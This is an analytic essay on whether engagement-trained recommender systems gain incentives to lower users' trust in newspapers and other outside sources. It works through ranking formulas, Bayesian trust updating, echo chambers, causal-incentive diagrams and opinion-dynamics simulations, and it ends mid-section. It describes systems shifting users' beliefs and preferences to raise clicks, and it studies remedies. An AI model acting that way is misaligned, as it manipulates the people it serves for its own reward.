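# Recommender systems' incentives to influence users' beliefs and trust in outside sources

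## How feeds are ranked and how trust in a source shapes belief

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as the posts in an X or Facebook feed, the videos YouTube suggests beside the current one, or the films on a Netflix home page. On social media, most of these systems rank items by predicted engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, watch time, replies, shares and return visits. People have long worried that such ranking alters what users believe, usually by showing them too little that contradicts them. Ranking might also affect beliefs less directly, by changing how much users trust outside sources. An outside source is one whose content a user can reach without the feed, such as a newspaper, a scientist or a health agency. A newspaper that also posts on X still counts, since its readers can go to its own site. Trust in a source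 is the probability a user gives to its reports being accurate.

People who think recommender systems may lower users' trust in outside sources disagree about the cause. Some hold that training a system to raise engagement rewards it for lowering that trust, because a user who has given up on newspapers has more time for the feed. Others think that training it to predict the next click is enough. Sceptics think users mostly bring their distrust with them. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of how feeds are ranked and how a sensible person responds to a source they only half trust.

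### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest platform to follow step by step because it has published the code behind its "For You" feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the release to 20 January. When a user opens the app, the software gathers recent posts by accounts the user follows, along with posts from the whole platform. To find the second group, X says, a model turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts.

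Next comes prediction. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, takes the user's past engagement and estimates the probability of fifteen different responses to each remaining post. Most of them are welcome to the platform, e.g. a like, a reply, a repost, a click, or a pause long enough to read. Four are unwelcome: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

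score = Σ (weight × probability of the response)

The ranking system then lowers the scores of posts from authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and shows the highest-scoring posts. None of the fifteen predictions concerns whether a post is accurate or how reading it affects the user's opinion of anyone else.

X's January description gives the ranking formula but not the weights, which strongly affect how posts rank. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports figures that a Business Insider reporter took from X's source code in August: about 20 points for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. If the model gives a post a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a copied link, the post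 scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12. A more argumentative post, with a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.5% chance of a copied link, scores 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.32 and ranks above the first, though users are less likely to like it.

Negative weights can reverse that order. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of successive releases of the code, gives the August weight on "not interested" as −43.2. A 0.5% chance of that tap therefore lowers the quarrelsome post's score by 0.216 to 0.104, below that of its milder rival. By December, on Mick's reading, the penalty had grown to −55.72 and a like was worth 0.708, so scores calculated from the August weights may not hold later.

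Other platforms work in broadly the same way with different targets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) gives Facebook's target as a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, and YouTube's as expected watch time. The target affects which content ranks highly. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, observes that people tend to cut intense experiences short, whether pleasant or not, so platforms that maximise viewing time also tend to recommend calmer material. An argument about how engagement ranking affects people may therefore hold for a feed ranked by replies but not for one ranked by viewing time. Order matters even when users have chosen every account in their feed, because they don't see every post. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only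 30% of the posts in their feeds.

### The next response, or many visits

All these scores concern what the user does with the item on the screen. Companies also care about longer-term outcomes, such as advertising revenue and whether people come back, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, there is no good way to measure how showing a particular post affects those outcomes. Companies instead use clicks and replies, which they can observe immediately for every item.

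A recommender is myopic if it is trained only to predict or maximise the response to the item shown now. A long-horizon recommender is trained to maximise engagement summed over many future visits, typically by reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward that can credit an action for what follows later. Let *s* be the user's present state, *a* the item, and *r*₁, *r*₂, … the engagement on this visit and the ones after it. The myopic recommender picks the item with the highest expected *r*₁ given *s* and *a*, while the long-horizon recommender picks the item with the highest expected sum *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ. The two can choose differently only if items change the user, because otherwise the later terms are the same whatever the system shows.

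Suppose item A gets a click 30% of the time and leaves that rate unchanged on later visits. Item B gets a click only 25% of the time but raises the user's click rate to 35% on each of the next ten visits. Over eleven visits, A brings 11 × 0.30 = 3.3 expected clicks and B brings 0.25 + 10 × 0.35 = 3.75. A myopic recommender shows A, while a long-horizon recommender that has estimated these numbers correctly shows B. The calculation is the same whether B gave the user a taste for chess or persuaded them that newspapers lie.

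A myopic recommender will also show B if B gets more clicks today. The user then changes in the same way, but training does not reward the system for the change. Once the changed user's clicks enter the training data, the recommendations shift too, creating a feedback loop.

A sentence such as "the algorithm wants people to distrust the press" mixes claims about incentives, learned behaviour and intentions, which need different evidence. A system has an incentive to change something if the change would raise its score on its objective, whether or not it has learned to make that change. Researchers can establish an incentive on paper from the objective and an assumption about how users respond. A learned behaviour is something the trained system actually does. Only observation or experiment can show it, because training may never have connected the change in the user with the later reward.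 An intention, in the ordinary sense, belongs to someone who aims at the result. In a company, memos and design documents would be evidence of one. Attributing an intention to software requires a further argument about what the software represents and plans for, which high engagement figures do not establish.

YouTube's early history illustrates the difference between an incentive and a company's intent. Before 2012, the site ranked videos by click-through rate, which rewarded misleading thumbnails. These became widespread, presumably because uploaders learned what worked at least as much as the ranking software did. YouTube responded by switching to watch time, which suggests it hadn't intended this result. An incentive can also have no effect because the system can't act on it. For example, engagement on one app would rise if a rival app went down, but changing the order of posts can't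 cause an outage.

### Beliefs, preferences and two kinds of trust

A feed can change a user's beliefs, preferences and trust in sources. A belief is the probability the user gives to a claim, such as that a vaccine is safe. A preference concerns what the user would rather watch or have. Trust in a source is strictly a belief about that source, but it has a special role because it determines how much the source's reports change the user's other beliefs.

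A user who stops opening a newspaper's articles about vaccines may have made up their mind, grown tired of the subject, or decided that the paper gets things wrong. The log contains the same missing clicks in each case. A model that uses engagement history can predict that the user will skip the next article without distinguishing between these explanations, but the ambiguity makes it hard to find out from behavioural data whether a feed has lowered trust.

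Trust in the platform is a separate matter. *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and Madry, 2022) treats recommendation as a game in which platform and user take turns. By its definition, the best long-run strategy for a user who trusts the platform is to do what suits them best at each moment. This kind of trust doesn't depend on whether the platform's content is true. For example, a Spotify listener who enjoys a song but doesn't "like" it, for fear of getting more by the same artist, does not trust the platform in this sense.

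Heavy use of a feed also doesn't imply trust in its owner. Edelson says close to 70% of US adults use social media, and describes distrust of the companies as almost as widespread. Many people evidently use feeds whose owners they distrust, and they may well trust particular accounts on them. Trust in newspapers could therefore fall without any rise in trust in Meta or X.

### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

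In *Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) distinguished two conditions that most writing on the subject had merged. An epistemic bubble is a network with inadequate coverage because relevant voices have been left out. Nguyen imagines someone who relies for news on a circle of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. That person would hear all about new opera but might miss the country's slide into fascism, because political reporting never reaches them, even though nobody in the circle has criticized political reporters.

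An echo chamber is a community whose members regard outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest and place unusually high trust in insiders. Membership requires agreement on core beliefs, including the reasons for this difference in trust. Nguyen takes the model case from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's 2008 study of the American talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh. His constant attacks on the "mainstream media" discredited in advance whatever those media might report, so his listeners could encounter opposing views every day without being persuaded.

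The remedies differ. On Nguyen's account, exposure to the missing material bursts a bubble, but in an echo chamber it achieves nothing or makes matters worse, and repair has to begin with trust between members and some outsider. *Epistemic bubbles and contextual discordance*, a reply to Nguyen, argues that bubbles are harder to burst than the literature has recognised. The account of echo chambers relies heavily on one body of work about conservative media, with further examples from Nguyen's own observation, but the distinction does not depend on how many echo chambers exist. James Nelson and James Webster found in 2017 that American liberals and conservatives visit the same media sites and spend comparable time on them, and concluded that bubbles and echo chambers were both largely a myth. Nguyen replies that such data count only against bubbles. Someone in an echo chamber can read the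 *New York Times* every morning while believing that it lies. Records of what people saw are therefore not enough to identify an echo chamber, which requires measuring trust.

Nguyen lists algorithmic filtering among the causes of bubbles, which can form by accident. Echo chambers are probably built deliberately, because they are such useful instruments of power. Nguyen's account leaves open whether a ranking system could produce an echo chamber's pattern of trust without anyone intending it.

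### How much one denial should move a belief

Nguyen also describes the members of echo chambers as "surprisingly close to rational", given the discrediting beliefs they start with. A small calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities from evidence, supports this.

Suppose a source is either reliable and right 90% of the time, or useless and right 50% of the time, like a coin toss. A user thinks the two are equally likely. The user's trust, meaning the accuracy they expect of a report, is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. The user is 80% sure of some claim, and the source denies it.

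If the claim is true, the user expects a denial with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. If it is false, the figure is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Hence:

- overall chance of a denial: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.38
- new belief in the claim: 0.24 / 0.38 = 63%

The denial also lowers the user's trust in the source. Given this user's beliefs, a reliable source would issue a denial with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and a useless one with probability 0.50. Because a denial is more likely from a useless source, the user's estimate of the chance that this one is reliable falls from 50% to 0.5 × 0.26 / 0.38 = 34%.

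A second user, only 20% sure of the claim, hears the same denial from the same source. This user would expect a reliable source to deny the claim with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, so the overall chance of a denial is 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.62, and the chance that the source is reliable rises to 0.37 / 0.62 = 60%. One report has lowered the source's standing with one listener and raised it with another, and neither has made a mistake. (Formal models of how trust diverges over time start from this effect.)

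Suppose something has already lowered the trust of the user who was 80% sure, so that they think the source is 20% likely to be reliable instead of 50%. A denial has probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42 if the claim is true and 0.58 if it is false. After the denial, the user's belief in the claim is 0.8 × 0.42 / (0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.58) = 0.336 / 0.452 = 74%.

| User | Belief in the claim | Chance that the source is reliable | Trust (expected accuracy of a report) |
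|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sure, source at even odds | 80% → 63% | 50% → 34% | 70% → 64% |
| 20% sure, source at even odds | 20% → 10% | 50% → 60% | 70% → 74% |
| 80% sure, source already at 20% | 80% → 74% | 20% → 12% | 58% → 55% |

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, give this reasoning a general form. They start from a list of axioms that together amount to Bayesian updating with complete trust. One of the axioms says that making a report proportionally rarer, whatever the truth, should leave the conclusions drawn from it alone. Drop that axiom and keep the rest, and the agent's new belief in a state of the world ω after a report *s* must be proportional to

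[τ σ(*s*|ω) + (1 − τ) ρ(*s*|ω)] × *p*(ω)

Here *p* is the old belief, σ gives the probability of the report if the source is as described, ρ gives its probability under some alternative, and τ is the weight on the source being as described. In the example, σ describes the 90% source, ρ describes the coin toss, and τ is 50% or 20%. Noor and Yang give the everyday example of an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, where the reader begins to suspect a scam because the request is so improbable. Partial trust also seems to be normal. They cite a 2026 experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not fully confident in the process that generated their information. This doesn't mean that people calculate correctly, and the percentages in the table are an ideal to compare them with rather than a forecast.

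Lowered trust thus weakens the effect of later evidence on a belief. The denial reduced the first user's confidence by 17 points when the user gave the source a 50% chance of being reliable, but by only 6 points when the user gave it a 20% chance. The loss of trust did not itself change the belief, which stayed at 80%. A study of the feed's effect on opinions about vaccines, for example, would have found none until the health agency spoke. Distrust protects true beliefs as well as false ones, and it benefits the user when the source really is useless. Nguyen's example is an anti-Nazi in 1930s Germany, who was right to distrust most of what people around them said.

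Repeated denials can still lower the user's belief. If the source, still starting at a 20% chance of being reliable, denies the claim three times, and each denial is a separate finding with its own chance of error, belief falls to 62%. That is about where a single denial took it when the source started at even odds. The chance that the source is reliable recovers to 23%, because an unreliable source answering at random would seldom give the same answer three times in a row. These results depend on the user accepting that the denials are separate. Nguyen notes that conspiracy theories undermine this assumption, since if every climate scientist is repeating one script, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than one. If the user takes the three denials for copies, belief falls only to 74%.

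A user may also suspect that a source, if not reliable, is hostile rather than merely useless, and is right only 30% of the time because it tends to say the opposite of the truth. If the user gives the source a 20% chance of being reliable, its expected accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%, which is worse than a coin flip, and a denial now raises belief in the claim from 80% to 0.464 / 0.548 = 85%. Nguyen calls a set of beliefs that works this way a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism. In a milder version, which Nguyen takes from the philosopher Endre Begby, someone tells followers beforehand that outsiders will deny the claim. The denial then gives the followers no new information, and the person who predicted it gains credit for having been right. The stronger version appeared among followers of Pizzagate, a theory that a child-trafficking ring operated in a Washington pizza restaurant.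 When one of them entered the building with a rifle, found no captive children and said so, the others concluded that he was a paid actor.

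## The view that engagement training rewards lowering trust in outside sources

On this view, users engage more with a feed when they stop trusting newspapers and health agencies, so training a system to raise engagement pushes it towards lowering that trust, whether or not anyone at the company wants it to. The view combines two arguments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues generally that changing users can be the best way to get clicks. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, makes a narrower claim about which change increases engagement.

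### Russell's argument about predictable users

Russell's best-known statement of the argument is in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Suppose a system's objective is to maximize the probability that users click on what it shows them. It can do this by finding items they already like, but Russell thinks it can do better by changing their preferences to make the users more predictable, because it can then show them items they will reliably click on. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this sense.

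Predictable preferences can help a recommender system get more clicks. For example, a moderate reader might click on 20% of political posts from either camp, while a partisan might click on 35% of posts from one camp and 5% from the other. Both average 20% across the two camps, but a system that knows the partisan's side can show only that side's posts and get a 35% click rate.

Russell ties the effect to reinforcement learning in particular. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) quotes him as saying that such learning changes the state of the world to maximise reward, and that here the state of the world "is your brain". According to the New Statesman's report on his 2021 Reith Lecture, he said that social media algorithms are not "particularly intelligent" but have more power over what people take in than any dictator has had.

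The general idea predates the book. *Unknowable Manipulators* (2017) describes a hypothetical algorithm tasked with selling dating-site memberships. It could advertise to people who are already lonely, or it could make people lonely by encouraging others in their social group to talk without them, and then advertise to them. The second strategy works by making users' alternatives worse, and an attack on newspapers would help a feed in the same way.

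Russell sometimes says that deployed systems already behave this way, not just that they have an incentive to. In the World Economic Forum interview *What is AI?* (2022), he says that the algorithms "have learned to manipulate people", but adds that this is according to mathematical models that he and others have built. Outsiders cannot access the records that would settle the question, which consist of trillions of clicks and swipes a week. He also says that people play a large part, since producers of clickbait and disinformation have exploited the same systems. His argument is therefore much stronger as an account of what the objective rewards than of what any platform's software has learned.

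This argument is also about preferences, not trust in newspapers. A user who distrusts the press might well be easier to predict, but Chaslot's claim offers a more direct reason why engagement training would reward distrust, which is that the user has fewer alternatives to the platform.

### Chaslot's claim and the chain behind it

Chaslot worked on YouTube's recommender from 2010 to 2011. In WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube’s Feedback Loop*, he recalls that one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site. He said much the same in the Columbia Journalism Review's *The YouTube ‘radicalization engine’ debate continues* (2020), adding that very little effort went into quality and that the company rejected his proposals for recommending better material.

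*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) reports Chaslot's 2018 argument that aiming for watch time had the side effect of creating an incentive for conspiracy theories, because people who came to believe that other media were lying to them spent longer on the site. Thomas and Uminsky compare this with Google's 2012 explanation that more viewing signals happier viewers. If Chaslot is right, more viewing can also come from people who have come to distrust other media, and watch time alone can't be used to tell the two causes apart.

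Chaslot's time at YouTube makes him well placed to describe what its engineers were aiming at, but none of these accounts includes a measurement of viewers' trust. The closest example comes from AlgoTransparency, the project he later founded to track YouTube's recommendations from outside. TNW's *‘YouTube recommendations are toxic,’ says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019) reports that, after the release of the Mueller report on Russia and Donald Trump's campaign, the project found that the analysis recommended from the most channels was a video from RT, a Russian state outlet, which attacked the mainstream media. Google replied that it could not reproduce the result. Even if correct, the finding shows only what YouTube recommended, not whether anybody believed it, and Chaslot himself said that nobody really understood why it had happened.

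Written out in full, the claim is a chain:

attack on the press → less trust → less use of outside sources → more time on the feed → higher score

This view first requires that outside sources compete with the feed. Someone with fifteen minutes for the news can spend them on a newspaper's site or on X, so one gains the time the other loses. But feeds also carry newspapers' articles, and the two can help each other, since a reader who enjoys those articles may open the app more often.

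For this view to hold, people must also use a source less when they distrust it. They have reason to, because a report from a barely trusted source hardly changes the reader's mind, as the earlier Bayesian example showed, and so is less worth reading. But people do read things they distrust. Nguyen's echo-chamber member, for example, reads the *New York Times* every morning.

The user must then spend the freed time on this feed rather than on television, a rival app or sleep, and the objective must count that time. An objective that totals watch time over many visits would count it. The fifteen predictions in X's ranking formula all concern the post currently on the screen, so a visit next week adds nothing to that post's score.

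Because the effects multiply, a small effect at any step reduces the overall effect. If an item makes a user drop ten visits to newspapers, the feed gains five visits if half of those go to it, but only one if a tenth do. The size of each effect is an empirical question for later sections. The reasoning so far shows only that all the steps could occur together, and that when they do, lower trust raises the score.

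### Two items and ten later visits

This example uses invented numbers to show how the incentive works and how large an effect must be to create it. Suppose a user will look for news on ten later occasions, and each time they choose the feed, it gets an average of 0.30 clicks. The system can show one of two items now.

Item A is an ordinary post. It gets 0.30 clicks today and leaves the user turning to the feed on 40% of the later occasions. Item B attacks the press. It gets only 0.25 clicks today, but afterwards the user turns to the feed 45% of the time. The expected totals are:

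- A: 0.30 + 10 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 1.50 clicks
- B: 0.25 + 10 × 0.45 × 0.30 = 1.60 clicks

As before, a myopic recommender shows A, and a well-informed long-horizon one shows B, which loses 0.05 clicks today but gains 0.15 later. B would break even if it raised the feed's share by 0.05 / (10 × 0.30) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points.

*A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) records three public replies from YouTube to its critics. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, denied that extreme content "drives a higher version of engagement". The company also said that its software takes account of more than viewing time, and that its recommendations cover a spectrum of opinion from which users can choose. Mohan's denial could be entirely true without refuting Chaslot's claim. In the example, item B gets fewer clicks than item A, but the claim depends on how much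 the user watches afterwards, including videos that have nothing to do with the press.

The point about other measures is a better reply. According to TNW, Google says that its recommendations draw on surveys, likes, dislikes and shares. If users who distrust newspapers do not report more satisfaction in surveys, a system that gives surveys enough weight will gain less from distrust. *A Longitudinal Analysis* objects that YouTube has not fully explained what these other factors are or how much each counts. A company can also act against the incentive directly. In June 2019 YouTube announced that it had cut viewing time from such recommendations by more than half.

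### A test for the incentive

Real systems involve far more than two items and ten visits, so it helps to be able to find an incentive without knowing the numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a method using causal influence diagrams, which show a decision problem as boxes and arrows. One box is the decision, here the choice of item. One or more are utilities, the quantities the system's training maximises. The rest are other features of the world. An arrow from one box to another means that the first directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop. The method deals with a single decision, but choosing a whole policy for many visits can count as one.

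Their own example is a recommender that chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the posts and the changed opinions together determine clicks. A version with outside trust has these arrows:

- item shown → clicks today → total clicks
- item shown → trust in newspapers → feed's share of later news visits → total clicks
- newspapers' actual accuracy → trust in newspapers

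Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on a feature X if influencing X is a means to higher utility. The definition relies on an odd but useful thought experiment. Keep the item that the best policy would show. Then let X, and only X, take the value it would have had if the system had shown some other item *d*. If the expected utility changes, X was doing some of the work. In symbols, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

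E[U with X set as *d* would set it] ≠ E[U]

given what the system knows when it decides.

The long-horizon recommender in the example shows B, for an expected total of 1.60 clicks. If it showed B but the user's trust stayed where A would have left it, the user would turn to the feed 40% of the time, and the expected total would be 0.25 + 10 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 1.45 clicks. Because the two totals differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on trust. The myopic recommender has no such incentive, because it shows A and its expected clicks today are 0.30 whatever happens to trust.

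Everitt and colleagues also prove that the diagram alone is enough to tell whether such an incentive is possible, meaning that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce it. An incentive on X is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. Trust in newspapers and the feed's share of later visits are both on such a path. Newspapers' actual accuracy is not, because the choice of item does not affect it in this diagram, although the feed might gain if newspapers became less accurate.

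A path therefore shows much less than a calculation. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives and that someone has to know the arrows beforehand. Drawing an arrow from trust to the feed's share assumes the most disputed part of Chaslot's chain.

The path also doesn't show whether the incentive is to raise or lower trust. The definition requires only that the two expectations differ, so a feed that gained by raising trust would also satisfy it. Suppose that a user who loses trust in newspapers also clicks less on newspaper articles in the feed, and that the later rate after item B is 0.27 instead of 0.30. B's total falls to 0.25 + 10 × 0.45 × 0.27 = 1.47, which is below A's 1.50. The diagram is the same, but the system now does better by not lowering trust in newspapers. This could be true of a platform full of newspaper links,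 and is probably less likely for one full of independent commentators.

The test also helps with design. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, an earlier version of this work, observes that a system has an incentive to control opinion only if posts affect opinion and opinion affects the objective. Designers can do little about the first condition, but they choose the objective. Both papers propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original state. In the two-item example, this means calculating later clicks as if the user would turn to the feed 40% of the time, whatever they had seen.

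| What the objective counts | Item A | Item B | Item shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks today | 0.30 | 0.25 | A |
| Clicks today and on later visits | 1.50 | 1.60 | B |
| The same, with the feed's share held at 40% | 1.50 | 1.45 | A |

The separate model must also leave out the effects of influence, or its predictions will reintroduce them. A designer might remove the reward for lowering trust but still reward the system for making the feed a habit. If the same posts do both, the system will go on showing them. *Incentives for Responsiveness* makes the general point that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little in practice when another variable serves as its proxy.

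A recommender can still change users' preferences after the incentive to do so is removed. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a simulation in which a recommender chose types of article for users whose preferences changed with what they saw. The training calculated rewards as though each user's preference for their favourite type grew slightly at each step, whatever the recommender showed. This removed the incentive to alter preferences, and they drifted more slowly than they had with the incentive. They still drifted because an accurate recommender shows people more of what they like, and in the simulation this strengthened their preferences.

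An incentive to change trust is also different from an intention to change it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that both have the same requirement in a diagram: the system's decision must affect the outcome, and the outcome must help the system achieve utility. A path through trust therefore makes intention possible, but whether a trained system shows item B because of B's effect on trust depends on the system.

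### Whether effects on people are too small to learn from

Many people who accept all this in principle doubt that it matters in practice. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a forum post about the passage in *Human Compatible*, zdgroff (2021) agrees that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users but is surprised by the claim that this is happening now. zdgroff argues that changing people is hard, and that any gain from doing so would be too small to notice against the noise in their behaviour and the much larger gain from showing them what they already want to click on.

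Users' existing tastes are a serious difficulty for this view. Item B was only 0.05 clicks behind A. If A had been a video the user was eager to see, with 0.45 clicks against B's 0.25, B would have needed to raise the feed's share by 0.20 / (10 × 0.30), or 6.7 percentage points, to make up the difference. It raised the share by only five points. A long-horizon recommender should therefore mostly show people what they like, and influence on trust will tend to decide between items that are about equally attractive today.

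Those choices come up constantly, though, and the break-even point falls as the number of later visits rises. With 100 later news visits instead of ten, B needs to raise the feed's share by only 0.17 points. An item that raised the share by 0.05 points for 1,000 visits would bring in 0.15 extra clicks, three times what B gives up today. These figures depend on the change lasting. If the user's old habits return after two visits, the break-even gain is 8.3 points.

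Russell answers in the World Economic Forum interview that the effects accumulate, so someone who gets hundreds of small nudges a day, for days on end, can end up far from where they began. That is plausible if the nudges all point in the same direction and don't wear off, but neither is guaranteed. For example, a user may see an attack on the press in the morning and a good newspaper investigation in the afternoon.

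A platform has so many users that it can average out much of the noise in their clicks. If the visits in the two-item example are independent of one another, one user's total varies by about 1.1 clicks either side of the average, far more than the difference of 0.10 between A and B. But if the system shows each item to 1,000 randomly chosen people, the typical chance error in the difference is about 0.05 clicks, and with 10,000 people each it is about 0.016. If B had raised the feed's share by only two points, its advantage would have been 0.01 clicks. To get the error down to half of that, the system would have needed about 100,000 people per item, which is a lot for a university experiment but few for a platform with a billion users.

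Companies care about gains of this size. *YouTube is experimenting with ways to make its algorithm even more addictive*, a repost of a news article, describes a live test of a change that gave less weight to clicks on videos near the top of the list of suggestions. Watch time rose by 0.24%, and Chaslot was "pretty confident" that YouTube would adopt the change quickly. According to his figure in WIRED, people spend 700 million hours a day watching videos that YouTube recommends, so a 0.24% gain would add about 1.7 million hours a day.

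That test measured a change that engineers had made on purpose. The effect of one post on trust is harder to measure, because a user sees thousands of other posts between seeing item B and choosing where to read the news next month. Few posts reach 100,000 suitable people before they are out of date, so a system would have to learn about a type of post, such as attacks on the press, by pooling many examples. It would also need some variation in who sees them. If attacks on the press go mainly to people who already dislike newspapers, those people will use the feed more afterwards whether or not the posts changed anything. Training experiments can show whether a learning system overcomes these difficulties. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reports that Russell has been part of a Berkeley-led team that looked for such effects.

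## The view that predicting the next click is enough

A recommender system could lower users' trust in newspapers without learning that distrust brings people back. If attacks on the press attract more clicks and replies than the other posts available, a system trained only to predict the next response will show them, and any loss of trust is a side effect. Other hostile or conspiratorial posts would spread in the same way. This view avoids zdgroff's objection that effects on people are too small and too slow for training to pick up, because a platform can record a click within seconds. But it assumes that such posts do attract more immediate clicks and that seeing them changes users.

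### Why the two explanations look alike

In the earlier two-item example, the attack on the press (item B) got 0.25 clicks today and the ordinary post (item A) got 0.30, so only the long-horizon recommender showed B. Suppose B instead gets 0.35 clicks today and still raises the feed's share of ten later news visits from 40% to 45%.

| What the objective counts | Item A | Item B with 0.25 clicks today | Item B with 0.35 clicks today |
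|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks today | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Clicks today and on later visits | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| The same, with the feed's share held at 40% | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.55 |

When B is popular today, the myopic and long-horizon recommenders both show it. Either way, the user loses the same amount of trust in outside sources and the feed gains the same number of later visits. But the myopic recommender has no incentive to change the user's trust.

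Cases like this would not let a researcher tell the two systems apart, even with a log of every recommendation and a measure of every user's trust. The informative cases are those in which one item does better today and another does better over time. A system that regularly gives up clicks today for items that bring users back is behaving as a planner would. But it may have just predicted today's clicks badly, so the researcher would also want to check that the pattern weakens where planning would help less, e.g. among users who are about to leave the platform.

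### A recommender that only counts clicks

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, work out what happens when a very simple recommender meets a user whose opinion can move. The user's opinion *o* on some issue lies between −1 and 1. At each step the recommender shows an article with position *p*, which is either −1 or +1, and the opinion becomes

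*o*(*t* + 1) = α*o*₀ + β*o*(*t*) + γ*p*(*t*)

The three weights add up to 1 and set how much the user relies on their original opinion *o*₀, their current opinion and the new article. Users prefer articles they agree with, so the probability of a click is ½ + ½ × *o* × *p*. A user with an opinion of 0.6 clicks on 80% of the articles from their own side and 20% of those from the other side.

The recommender keeps a tally of how often the user has clicked on each position when shown it. It then shows the more successful position with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε, to keep testing. It makes no forecast of the user's future opinion. If position +1 takes the lead and keeps it, the user's expected opinion settles at

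[α*o*₀ + γ(1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ)

and if −1 keeps the lead, the plus sign becomes a minus.

In one of the simulations, the user's opinion starts at 0.30, α and γ are both 0.15, and ε is 0.05. If the positive articles take the lead, the formula gives a final opinion of 0.60, and the user clicks 77% of the time. With articles chosen at random, the final opinion would be 0.15 and the user would click 50% of the time. In the first case the user ends up twice as far from neutral as they began, although the software only counted past clicks.

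If negative articles happen to get ahead early, the same user's opinion instead settles at −0.30, where the user clicks 63.5% of the time. The tally then keeps negative articles ahead, because the user now prefers them. A planner would switch to mostly positive articles. By the formulas, this would lose clicks at first, but the opinion would recover quickly enough to put the system ahead by the tenth article. The click-counter has changed the user's opinion and gets fewer clicks than it could have, as one would expect of a side effect.

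Rossi and colleagues also show that, for a given user, the gain in clicks over random recommendation depends only on how far the recommendations have shifted the user's opinion. This close link between clicks and influence is partly due to the model's assumptions. Every headline shifts the user's opinion, whether or not the user clicks on it, nothing outside the feed does, and there are no moderate articles to recommend.

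### More positions, more users and real people

The absence of moderate articles matters a great deal. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, Davidson and Ye (2025) simulated 500 users over 1,000 rounds, with a recommender that scored items by the user's past likes and watch time and by each item's general popularity. When the only items were the two extremes, opinions moved sharply apart. When they added one neutral item, it went viral and drew most users towards the middle. With eleven or more positions available and the same settings, opinions hardly changed on average.

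With 21 positions, the recommender could still produce polarisation if it stuck more strictly to its highest-scoring items. At strict settings, a population that started out mostly moderate became about 34% more spread out and scored 69% higher on a measure of extreme opinion. An already divided population became slightly less divided. Giving general popularity more than half the weight also reduced polarisation, because everyone then tended to see the same mild item.

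That last result partly reflects how the model treats neutral items. The simulated users watch half of any neutral item, whatever their opinion, but skip nearly all of an item they strongly oppose. A neutral video can therefore shift a committed partisan, and this may be too optimistic. The users are also very easily influenced, keeping only a 10% attachment to their original opinions.

Neither model bases its users' behaviour on data. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) measured how people behave and then modelled a ranking whose users behave that way. They showed 432 Americans lists of ten news items about a single event, from outlets across the political spectrum, and asked each person to click on one and say whether they would like or share it. People clicked somewhat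 more on items near the top and considerably more on items from their own political side. About half of those on the far left and far right said they would like or share what they had clicked on, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

In the main experiment, 1,534 people used news lists whose order changed as others clicked. One version gave an item one point per click and showed everyone the same order. The other kept separate rankings for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning users, and gave 101 points for a click followed by a like or share. In the second version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme news from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. The average rank of extreme-right items rose from 7.7 to 3.2 in the list shown to right-leaning users.

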